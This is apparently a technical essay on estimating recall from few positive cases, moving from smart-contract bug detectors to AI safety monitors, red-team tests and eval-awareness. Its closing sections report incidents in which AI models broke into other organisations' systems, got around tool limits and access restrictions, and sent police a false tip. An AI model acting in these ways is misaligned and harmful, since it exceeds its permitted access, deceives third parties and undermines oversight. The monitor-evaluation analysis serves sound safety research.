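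| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A rare class has at most 49 labelled positives. Even if the developers trained on none of them and the detector found them all, the lower bound on recall would be 94.1%, so no test on a rare class can show a recall of 95% at this level of confidence. The 33 delegatecall cases in di Angelo and Salzer's merged collection could show at most 91%, and the seven self-destruct cases at most 65%. At 90% confidence, 45 cases would be enough to show a recall of 95%.

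These are minimum numbers, and a good detector can easily fail such a test. One with a true recall of 97% would find all 59 cases only about one time in six. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) calculated how many cases would give a classifier an 80% chance of passing. The classifier sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency, and it had to show a recall above 91% on critical cases. The number of critical cases needed rises as the true recall gets closer to 91%, from 145 at a true recall of 97% to 365 at 95% and 1,535 at 93%. Bayizere used a slightly stricter confidence level than the tables here.

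### When the detector misses some

Without any correction for imbalance, CodeBERT found four of the nine vulnerable test functions in the Asterisk set. The lower bound is now the recall at which finding four or more would have a probability of 5%. At a true recall of 17%, the probabilities are:

| Functions found | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.7% |
| 1 | 34.5% |
| 2 | 28.2% |
| 3 | 13.5% |
| 4 or more | 5.1% |

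The exact lower bound is 16.9%. The same reasoning, applied to the chance of finding four or fewer, gives an upper bound of 75%. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson method, after a 1934 paper. The test shows little more than that CodeBERT finds some of these functions and misses others.

### Error bars for small AI evaluations

Many AI researchers use a simpler error bar, which relies on the bell curve:

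score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n)

When a detector catches five out of five positive cases, the confidence interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) is 100% ± 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. In the paper's simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test results at random, also did badly. For five out of five, it also gives 100% ± 0, because every new sample consists of five catches.

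In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) reached a similar conclusion from simulations with 15 to 100 cases and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 cases. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so it would report none for any of DLVA's five rare classes.

Both papers recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves better near 0% and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every recall as equally likely. They consider the exact method too cautious. As one-sided bounds, the three compare as follows:

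| Result | Exact | Bayesian | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| 49 of 49 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

A cautious lower bound is an advantage when the claim is about safety. A detector with a true recall of 64% would find all five cases in 11% of tests. In each of those tests the Wilson lower bound would be 65%, which is too high, although the bound should be too high in at most 5% of tests. Wilson intervals have about the right coverage when averaged over many possible recalls, which is what Bowyer and colleagues measured, but not at every recall. With 49 cases, the three methods give similar lower bounds, and none reaches 95%.

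### Comparing two detectors

With over-sampling, CodeBERT found six of the nine functions instead of four. Both versions were tested on the same functions, so McNemar's test uses only those on which they disagreed, since only those can show which version is better. The result most favourable to over-sampling would be that it found the same four functions and two more. If the two versions were equally good, two disagreements would both favour the same version half the time.

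In the exact test, six disagreements must all go the same way before the probability falls below 5% (2 × 1/64, or 3%). With five it is 6%, so on a class with five test positives, the difference would not pass even if one detector found all five and the other found none. Arawjo recommends a less strict version, the mid-p test, for which five disagreements in the same direction are enough.

Sun and colleagues' comparison of EvoVuln with Claude Code shows how much more a test can establish with a few dozen positive cases than with six. EvoVuln found four of the six precision issues and Claude Code found none, but two equally good detectors would differ at least this much one time in eight. On price manipulation, EvoVuln found 37 of 42 cases and Claude Code found 27. The published counts do not show which contracts each system found, but in the overlap least favourable to EvoVuln, it alone found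 15 and Claude Code alone found five. Equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven only 4% of the time. The difference in recall on price manipulation is therefore probably real, while the difference on precision issues could easily be chance.

### Copies and near-copies

All these calculations assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. Bayizere's evaluation set had 17,942 rows, but a program generated them from nine sentences by varying the greeting, the time expression and the ending. Bayizere argues that such a set counts as closer to nine cases than to 17,942.

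A standard formula gives the effective number of cases for n contracts in families of m near-copies:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two members of a family. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a detector finds all of 60 buggy contracts, which form ten families of six:

| ρ | Effective number | Approximate lower bound on recall |
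|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 84% |
| 1 | 10 | 74% |

A test with no misses cannot show which row applies, because ρ describes whether misses occur together. The cautious choice is to count families.

Duplicate contracts are not a problem in a random sample of deployed contracts. He, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Code Clones in the Ethereum Smart Contract Ecosystem*, found that over 96% of 10 million contracts had duplicates, so a pattern that appears six times in a random sample is probably common on the blockchain. But researchers rarely sample bugs at random. For example, the 222 inserted bugs in DLVA's second test came from at most ninety code snippets.

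### Cross-validation

A developer with 33 positive cases needs them for both training and testing. Cross-validation, which Wu and colleagues used on flaws in ordinary software, makes this possible. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts and tests on each in turn, using a detector trained on the other nine. Together, the tests cover all 33 positive cases, and each detector still trains on about 30 of them.

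If the detectors found all 33, the binomial bound would be 91%, but that bound assumes the results are independent. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their data, so a wrong label or an unusual contract can cause the same mistake in several rounds. If every pair of the 33 cases had a correlation of only ρ = 0.05, the formula above would give an effective number of 13 and a bound of about 79%.

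*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) explains that the usual error bar leaves out the correlation from shared training data, and that the held-out results of one run cannot give an unbiased estimate of the variance. In the simulations in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025), two practical estimators of this variance were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low.

Cross-validation also measures detectors trained on slightly less data than the final one. Using its results to judge the final detector therefore assumes that training is stable, meaning that a few examples more or less would hardly change what the detector finds. This is doubtful for a class with ten examples. Near-copies must also stay in the same part, or the detector will train on near-copies of its test cases.

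Still, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that cross-validation makes benchmark results considerably less noisy. Cross-validation is usually better than testing once on three or four cases, as long as nobody treats the 33 results as independent.

### Borrowing from other classes

Results on other bug classes may also be informative. DLVA found all the test positives in five rare classes, 32 in total:

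| Bug class | Found | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected self-destruct | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| Reused name of a built-in function or variable | 7 of 7 | 65% |
| Reentrancy | 6 of 6 | 61% |
| Assembly code in a read-only function | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| Dangerous delegatecall | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| All five pooled | 32 of 32 | 91% |

The 91% is a valid lower bound on the average recall, weighted by the number of positive test cases in each class. It applies to each class only if all five have the same recall. Suppose DLVA's recall were 55% for delegatecall and 100% for the other four classes. It would still find all 32 positive cases in 5% of tests, just as it would with 91% recall in every class. Its average recall would be 93%, which is above the bound, but its recall for delegatecall would be 36 points below it.

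A detector's recall is sometimes similar across bug classes. On large contracts that did not resemble a training contract, DLVA's recall was 84% for reentrancy, 83% for delegatecall and 91% for self-destruct. But recall for the smaller of Nguyen's two models ranged from 28% to 100% across classes.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling all classes and treating each one separately. It assumes that the classes' true recalls scatter around a common average, estimates that average and the scatter, and pulls each class's score towards the average, with small classes' scores moving most. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a version in which information from other classes acts like extra test cases. If the average recall estimated from the other classes were 90%, and it carried as much weight as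 ten cases, the lower bound for delegatecall would rise from the Bayesian 61% to 81%.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a related method on language models' answers to questions sorted by topic. For each group of questions,

estimate = w × (prediction from other groups) + (1 − w) × (the group's own score)

w = s² / (s² + A)

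where s² is the variance of the group's own score due to chance and A is the variance of the groups' true scores around the predictions. With ten questions per group, the method reduced the average squared error by 19%, about as much as two extra questions per group would have done. With fifty, the reduction was 14%.

The same formula can hide a weak class. In the invented test from the start, the detector found two of ten delegatecall bugs, a recall of 20%, so the variance s² is 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. If many other classes have recalls around 90% with a standard deviation of ten points, then A = 0.01, w is 0.62, and the estimate for delegatecall rises to 63%.

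Fogliato and colleagues warn that their intervals have the stated coverage only on average across classes. With twenty classes, 95% intervals could always contain the true value for nineteen and never for the twentieth. They also advise against using the method when only some of the classes are of interest.

DLVA caught all 32 positive cases, so the usual estimates of s² and A are both zero, and w becomes 0/0. A fully Bayesian model avoids this by starting from a prior, an assumption about how much classes differ. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer such models for AI evaluations with fewer than twenty data points, and they consider it an advantage that the user has to state the prior openly. But with five classes and no misses, the data contain almost no information about how much the classes differ, so the bound for delegatecall would depend mainly on the prior.

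### Labelling where bugs are likely

Many more examples of a rare class may exist on the blockchain, but finding them by reading contracts at random is slow. If one contract in 1,000 has the bug, finding 59 positives requires labelling about 59,000 contracts.

A quicker method is to label mostly contracts that are likely to have the bug, then correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each labelled contract by the number of contracts it represents. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 contracts and flags 1,000, of which 80 have the bug. It misses 20 among the 99,000 it passes, so its true recall is 80%. A researcher labels 200 of the flagged contracts and finds about 16 with the bug. Each counts for five, which gives an estimate of about 80, the correct total for the flagged contracts.

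The missed bugs are harder to count. If the researcher labels 200 of the passed contracts at random, there is a 96% chance that none has the bug, in which case the estimated recall is 100%. If one does, it represents an estimated 495 missed contracts with the bug, and the estimated recall drops to 14%.

The detector's scores can help choose which contracts to label. If 18 of the 20 missed bugs are among the 2,000 contracts just below the threshold, labelling 200 of those should turn up about two, each counting for ten, which gives an estimate of around 80%. This assumes that the detector scores missed bugs higher than clean contracts. Bugs that it scores very low would remain hidden, and they may be the most important ones.

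*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) presents such a method for image classifiers whose targets appear in at most one image in 1,000. It labels images in batches and uses each batch to improve its estimate of the probability that an image with a given score is positive. With 100 labels, its F1 estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.07. To save labels, it samples only from the highest-scoring images. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undercount missed positives, but found that the reduction in variance outweighed the bias. This trade-off is reasonable for estimating F1 but risky for estimating recall on a dangerous bug.

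Arawjo describes another way to get more information from a few human labels, called prediction-powered inference. An automatic judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample is used to correct the overall result. If the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels is 0.4, the method gives about the same precision as one and a half times as many human labels used alone. The method requires a random sample, and a random sample of contracts would contain few or no positives for a rare bug, so it is better suited to common classes.

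### Why the false positive rate is easier to measure

Clean contracts are plentiful, so a test can measure the false positive rate well even when it measures recall poorly. For reentrancy in small contracts, DLVA wrongly flagged 56 of 1,375 contracts. The false positive rate is therefore between about 3% and 5%, while the six bugs DLVA found show only that recall is above 61%.

Six positive cases are enough for some decisions. At a base rate of one in 1,000, DLVA's precision would be between about 1% and 3% anywhere in these ranges, so a user can conclude that nearly all its alarms would be false, but not how many bugs it would miss.

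A large sample can still be unrepresentative. DLVA raised no false alarms on the 420 contracts that Slither and Mythril had both classified as safe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate for such contracts is about 0.7%, but its rate on the full set was 4.1%. Testing more of these easy contracts would have tightened this bound without bringing it any closer to 4.1%.

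## How AI safety monitors are tested now

Developers of AI safety monitors usually fix the false positive rate first, because it is easier to measure with plenty of harmless traffic, and then measure recall at that rate. The recall figure often pools several kinds of harm and sometimes includes many requests that the AI system would have refused anyway.

### Three kinds of monitor

A trained text classifier is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled conversations to output a harm score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic fine-tuned small versions of its model Claude on artificial conversations, using a written set of rules about these weapons (the "constitution").

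A probe reads the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. Developers fit the weights on labelled examples. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. However, each new model needs a new probe, as Wu and Wei (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*.

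The remaining kind of monitor is a general language model that reads a written policy and decides whether a request breaks it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini models in a similar way, with a fixed prompt for detecting help with cyberattacks. Such a monitor needs no labelled examples for training, but it is expensive to run on every request.

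Developers often combine these monitors. In Anthropic's latest system, a probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned classifier. The final score for each conversation passed on is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

A typical test has three steps:

1. The developer runs the monitor on ordinary requests, for example 10,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
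2. The developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags a chosen share of them, often 1%, which here is 100 requests.
3. The developer runs the monitor on a set of harmful requests and reports the share it flags.

Testing a monitor on 10,000 harmless requests gives a precise estimate of its false positive rate. If it flags 100 of them, the 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. The rate can also carry over fairly well to real use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three systems using a target of 0.1% on WildChat, and the systems then flagged between 0.04% and 0.07% of Anthropic's production traffic. But when harmful requests are rare, many of the flagged requests may be harmless even if the false positive rate is low.

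Many researchers also report AUROC, which is the AUC that Hu and colleagues used for smart contracts, here applied to harmful and harmless requests. A high AUROC can go with low recall, because a harmful request has to outscore about 99% of harmless ones before the monitor flags it. If every harmful request outscored exactly 95% of the harmless ones, AUROC would be 0.95 and recall would be zero. A more realistic case is one in which both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width:

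| AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

### Requests that the model answers

A monitor prevents little harm by flagging a request the protected model would refuse anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) therefore measured monitors' recall separately on requests the model answers and requests it refuses. The protected model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google.

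Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used three wordings of each. Two language models and two human readers checked that the wordings asked for the same thing. The tested model produced eight responses to each wording. A request counted as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. The tested model answered 340 requests in the first wording, 71 in the second and 12 in the third.

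Karne tested seven monitors, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat requests. These are the results for the first wording:

| Monitor | Kind | AUROC | Recall, 307 refused requests | Recall, 340 answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Trained classifier | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | Trained classifier | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | Trained classifier | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
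| gpt-oss-safeguard | Policy reader | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | Probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | Probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | Probe | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard the gap may be negligible, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two catch rates runs from 1.0 to 1.3. The two ordinary probes had a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard but caught less than half as many of the answered requests.

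Karne's explanation is that wording affects the monitors and the protected model in similar ways, so they tend to fail on the same requests. Combining monitors therefore helped little. At an overall false positive rate of 1%, no pair in which either monitor could raise the alarm did better than the best single monitor.

An alternative explanation is that the answered requests were milder. Karne had two automated graders judge the responses to 344 requests that the model refused in the third wording but answered in another. Both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of them. Refused requests were also easier to catch within each broad category of harm. Mildness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the answered requests could still be somewhat milder within a category.

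For the third wording, the results for answered requests depend on only 12 cases. Qwen3Guard caught nine of them (exact 95% interval for recall 43% to 95%) and gpt-oss-safeguard caught five (15% to 72%), so it is uncertain which monitor has the higher recall. This problem gets worse as models refuse more reliably, because fewer answered requests are left for testing their monitors.

The split also depends on the protected model. When Karne replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, the number of requests answered in the first wording rose from 340 to 482. The ratios for the four monitors that read text then ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. A developer who changes the protected model therefore has to measure this recall again, even if the monitor stays the same.

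Recall on refused requests still has some value. A model that answers a request one time in twenty would refuse it eight times in a row 66% of the time, and Karne would then have counted the request as refused. Flagging refused requests can also help a company find an account that keeps trying.

Karne breaks the results down into eight broad categories of harm, with 21 to 130 requests each, and lists the ratio of the two recalls for each category, without intervals. But Llama Guard 3 caught none of the roughly 21 answered requests about cyberattacks, so its recall on such requests is probably below 13%. The most sensitive categories are missing because the language model that Karne used to reword requests refused to handle them. The average does not cover them, just as Abdelaziz and Hobor's average does not cover the smart-contract classes they dropped.

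### What laboratories publish about each harm

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's monitors on about 7,000 conversations in which red-teamers, people who try to defeat the safeguards, had sought help with weapons. With the best probe, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, or roughly 100 conversations if the rate applies to all 7,000. The main results combine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If fewer than fifty conversations concerned one of these types, the probe could have missed all of them without exceeding the 1.4%.

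In a second test, red-teamers attacked the live systems, trying to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked for more than five of the eight. They report the number found per thousand attempts. The table gives it per million, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the published counts:

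| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust, but the intervals overlap heavily. A system only as robust as the previous generation would still have had one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if attempts were independent, when one red-teamer may submit many variations on an idea.

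The definition of a high-risk vulnerability can also hide a class that the monitor detects poorly. The eight questions cover four kinds of weapon, an average of two each. An attack method that always worked for biological weapons, but for nothing else, would not count as high-risk unless more than five of the questions were about them. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on methods that work for most questions because these are especially useful to an attacker, but someone who wants to build a biological weapon does not need help with the other three kinds.

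Kramár and colleagues studied only cyberattacks, but they published separate results for different types of input. Their "selected probe" is the design they chose for further experiments. The attention probe and linear probe are earlier designs trained on the same short inputs. The table shows recall for each type of attack, calculated from the published miss rates:

| Monitor | Overall error | Short requests | Very long inputs | Several-turn conversations | Known jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming |
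|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 2.0% | 91% | 94% | 86% | 91% | 79% |
| Selected probe | 2.6% | 91% | 97% | 74% | 98% | 58% |
| Attention probe | 3.5% | 90% | 12% | 64% | 98% | 57% |
| Linear probe | 6.2% | 86% | 1% | 37% | 30% | 52% |

The attention probe has an overall error of 3.5% even though it missed 88% of the attacks in very long inputs. The overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions 2. Kramár and colleagues argue that attacks are very rare, so a monitor should almost never flag ordinary requests. They set the thresholds by minimising the same kind of average on validation data, not by fixing a false positive rate.

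The published overall errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated weight of 5. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall from second to fourth among the 16 monitors compared. Readers can check this only because Kramár and colleagues published the separate error rates.

The percentages that Kramár and colleagues report imply test sets of 431 short attacks, 259 conversations and 231 very long inputs. These are large enough to give useful confidence intervals, such as about 68% to 79% for the selected probe's recall on conversations. But the test sets contain fewer separate requests than inputs, because they made both the jailbreak and the red-teaming sets by altering the short attacks. They also placed harmful requests at three different positions in long inputs, so the 231 inputs may contain only 77 requests. The main results combine different kinds of cyberattack, such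 as phishing and malware, so they could hide low recall for one kind.

### Monitors for an AI system's own behaviour

Real positive cases are scarcer when the monitor is meant to detect misbehaviour by the AI system itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal agents. It has four automated layers: probes, a language model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human staff then respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has red-teamers try to evade detection.

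Recorded incidents are the most realistic positive cases, but they include only those that a person or an automated system noticed. An audit can find others, but a random audit will find few, just as labelling contracts that a detector passed finds few missed bugs.

In March 2026, OpenAI gave figures for an earlier version of its monitoring. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade outlet, the company had monitored tens of millions of coding runs by internal agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate red-teaming. None triggered the highest level, which is meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

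There were no alerts for serious misalignment in tens of millions of runs, so such alerts must be very rare. Serious misalignment itself could be more common, because a missed case produces no alert. Researchers also can't estimate recall for serious misalignment from real traffic when nobody has found a real case.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. How much this shows depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported five incidents, the lower bound on recall would be 55%, and with fifty it would be 94%. Either bound would apply only to misbehaviour that employees can notice, so the sample would exclude agents that hid their actions well, which may also be the hardest for a monitor to catch.

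Fixed tests can also fail because the AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this as "eval-awareness". Smart contracts don't have this problem because testing a contract doesn't change its code.

### Finding false alarms with few labels

Monitors for agents can raise many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of dataset and monitor. In each combination, between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in real use, where unsafe runs are much rarer than in research datasets. Raising the threshold would not have cleanly separated the false alarms from the genuine ones, because their scores were similar.

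Yan and colleagues tried to rank the alarms from most to least likely to be false, without labelling any alarms for training. They used a small set of agent runs that people had verified as safe and that the monitor had not flagged. Like Guan and Law's detector for smart contracts, the method learns what safe cases look like. But these runs don't represent all safe runs, because they exclude false alarms, which are safe runs that the monitor flagged.

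The method tries to correct for this in three ways:

1. It shifts the numerical representations of the verified safe runs towards those of flagged runs, so that they look more like false alarms.
2. It trains several models to rank safe runs above alarms, but puts less pressure on alarms that look as if they might be safe.
3. It trains a final model on the rankings that those models agree on, then adjusts the order using similarities among the alarms.

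Yan and colleagues measured the ranking with AUPRC, which is roughly the average precision as a reviewer works down the list, with false alarms as the cases to be found. The method's AUPRC averaged 0.64 over the four combinations, between 5 and 17 points above eight existing methods. A random order would score about the same as the share of false alarms, which was between 0.39 and 0.58, so the improvement over random order is moderate.

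If reviewers could check only 5% of the 510 alarms, or about 26, they would find a third more false alarms than with the best existing method. That difference is probably no more than six or seven alarms.

This could save reviewers time, but it cannot show how many unsafe runs the monitor missed, because every case in the list is an alarm. Reviewing the most likely false alarms first also leaves the genuine incidents until last, so a team responding to live alerts should start with the alarms most likely to be genuine.

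### Updating a monitor from a few examples

When a new harm appears, a developer may have only a few dozen examples for training a probe. Wu and Wei measured how much a probe can learn from so few. They built six datasets, covering false statements, flattery of a user's mistaken beliefs, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. Each contains up to a million labelled examples in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair, one positive and one negative, differ only in the part that decides the label. Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labels and tested them on 36,000 other examples. Like Hu and colleagues with Vyper, they simulated scarcity by withholding labels they already had.

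The probe's error, 1 − AUROC, starts near 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards a floor:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × H / (D + H)

D is the number of labels, and H is the number needed to get halfway from guessing to the floor. Both H and the floor fall as the protected model gets larger. For false statements, H was 8,200 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for one with 72 billion. Both belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The formula gives these values of AUROC:

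| Labels, half of them positive | 0.5 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 98 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

A rare class has at most 49 positive cases, which corresponds to the row with 98 labels. If the scores follow bell curves, even the larger model's AUROC of 0.63 would mean a recall of only about 3% at a 1% false positive rate.

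Results in practice may be better than those in the table, which are for a complex probe that reads every layer of the network. With few labels, a simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token performs better. On a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, it performed better up to about 9,100 labels. Newer models may also need fewer labels. At the same model size, H was about an eighth as large for the Qwen3.5 family as for Qwen2.5.

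Wu and Wei also deliberately made their datasets hard. On some public safety datasets, a probe came close to a perfect AUROC with only 32 labels, which they attribute to wording that gives the label away. A few dozen examples may therefore be enough to detect a harm with a distinctive vocabulary, but the probe may be recognising the vocabulary rather than the harm. This matters because, in Karne's results, recall changed with the wording even when the request stayed the same.

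Latent Guard, one of the monitors in Karne's test, works much like the prototype method for smart contracts. It takes its averages from 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. It caught 24% of answered requests in the first wording, while the two probes trained on 3,000 requests caught 21% and 22%. More examples of the same sort evidently did not help much. But the 100 harmful requests were of many kinds, so the test does not show how well a monitor learns one new kind of harm.

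Karne had more success by changing which examples the monitor learned from. Qwen3Guard originally caught 24% of 105 answered requests that Karne had kept for testing. These are its results after fine-tuning on 450 other harmful requests with different additions:

| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | False positives on harmless requests in the first wording style |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24% | 0.6% |
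| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless requests | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless requests | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

When only harmful requests appeared in all three wordings, the monitor learned to treat a style of wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples in the same wordings mostly corrected this. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added buggy Vyper contracts but no safe ones.

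Adding harmless examples to the training set can also lower a monitor's recall. When Karne added 1,350 safe requests that resemble harmful ones to the training set with the original wordings, recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. A developer who updates a monitor after complaints about false alarms could therefore lose most of its recall without noticing, unless they retest it on harmful requests.

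A developer can make a policy-reading monitor cover a new harm by editing its policy, without any training. In Karne's test, gpt-oss-safeguard was given a policy written for a different monitor and had the highest recall, 55%, on answered requests in the first wording. But rewriting the instructions does not always help. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their Gemini monitors and found no significant improvement. Editing a policy leaves every labelled case free for testing, as do coding agents that search for bugs without examples.

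## Making test cases for harms that have rarely happened

Keeping every labelled case for testing helps only if some cases exist. For the rarest harms, developers have to search for positive cases or make them. Smart-contract researchers faced the same shortage and began inserting bugs into real contracts.

### Inserting bugs into contracts

*How Effective Are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?* (Ghaleb and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes SolidiFI, the program used to create the dataset of the same name. SolidiFI parses a contract to find every place where a given type of bug could go, then changes the code in one of three ways. It can add a ready-made snippet, such as a function that pays out before it updates the balance. It can rewrite existing code, for example to check `tx.origin` instead of the direct caller. Or it can remove a protection, such as the line that stops the program when a payment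 fails. It logs the location of every change.

A log of the inserted bugs lets researchers count the ones a tool misses. When a tool runs on ordinary code, they can check what it flags, but they rarely know what it missed. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman inserted 9,369 bugs of seven types into 50 contracts and ran six analysis tools on them. Every tool missed bugs of types its makers said it could detect.

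Inserted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones. The dataset's 350 labels correspond to 50 contracts with seven bug types each, and each label covers about 27 inserted bugs. A detector that judges whole contracts needs to find only one of them. Many of the inserted functions and variables also have names that end in a tag for the bug type, such as `_txorigin`, which a learned detector could memorise. As Salzano and colleagues objected, the inserted code also has little to do with the rest of the contract.

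For smart contracts, there is little direct evidence on how much easier inserted bugs are to detect than natural ones. DLVA found nearly all the inserted bugs in its test, but its tests on hand-checked natural bugs covered other bug types. A better comparison comes from ordinary software. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers, programs that feed software many varied inputs to make it crash, on 20 targets. The fuzzers found inserted bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones. The gap could be smaller for learned detectors, because they read the code while fuzzers run it.

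If inserted bugs are easier to detect, a low score on them is more informative than a high one, because a tool that misses easy bugs will probably miss hard ones too, but finding the easy ones doesn't rule out missing the rest.

### Searching past logs

AI developers can look for real positive cases in records of a model's past work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

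Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which staff thought Claude might have reached the internet, and it found three of the incidents. Staff later noticed that the search had left out a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass kept the 9.2 million (2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity. Finding all four known incidents gives a lower bound of 47% on the search's recall. Even that may be too high, because staff already knew about the four when they designed the search.

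Positive cases from a log search, like OpenAI's recorded incidents, include only what someone or something noticed. There can also be very few of them. OpenAI's four incidents covered seven runs, and in four of those runs the same model attacked the same target.

Anthropic tried several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One set of cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers for Claude Code's autonomous mode would have blocked two. The lower bounds on recall are 37% and 14% respectively, so three incidents are too few to show which set is better.

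Even a single miss can give developers a specific weakness to look for. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because that reasoning led them to treat the model's surroundings as simulated.

### A false tip to the police

A search for break-ins may overlook milder harms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers four other kinds of behaviour:

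- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link shorteners to get around limits on a web-reading tool

Anthropic considers these much less severe than the break-ins and says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description, but the page contained no description.

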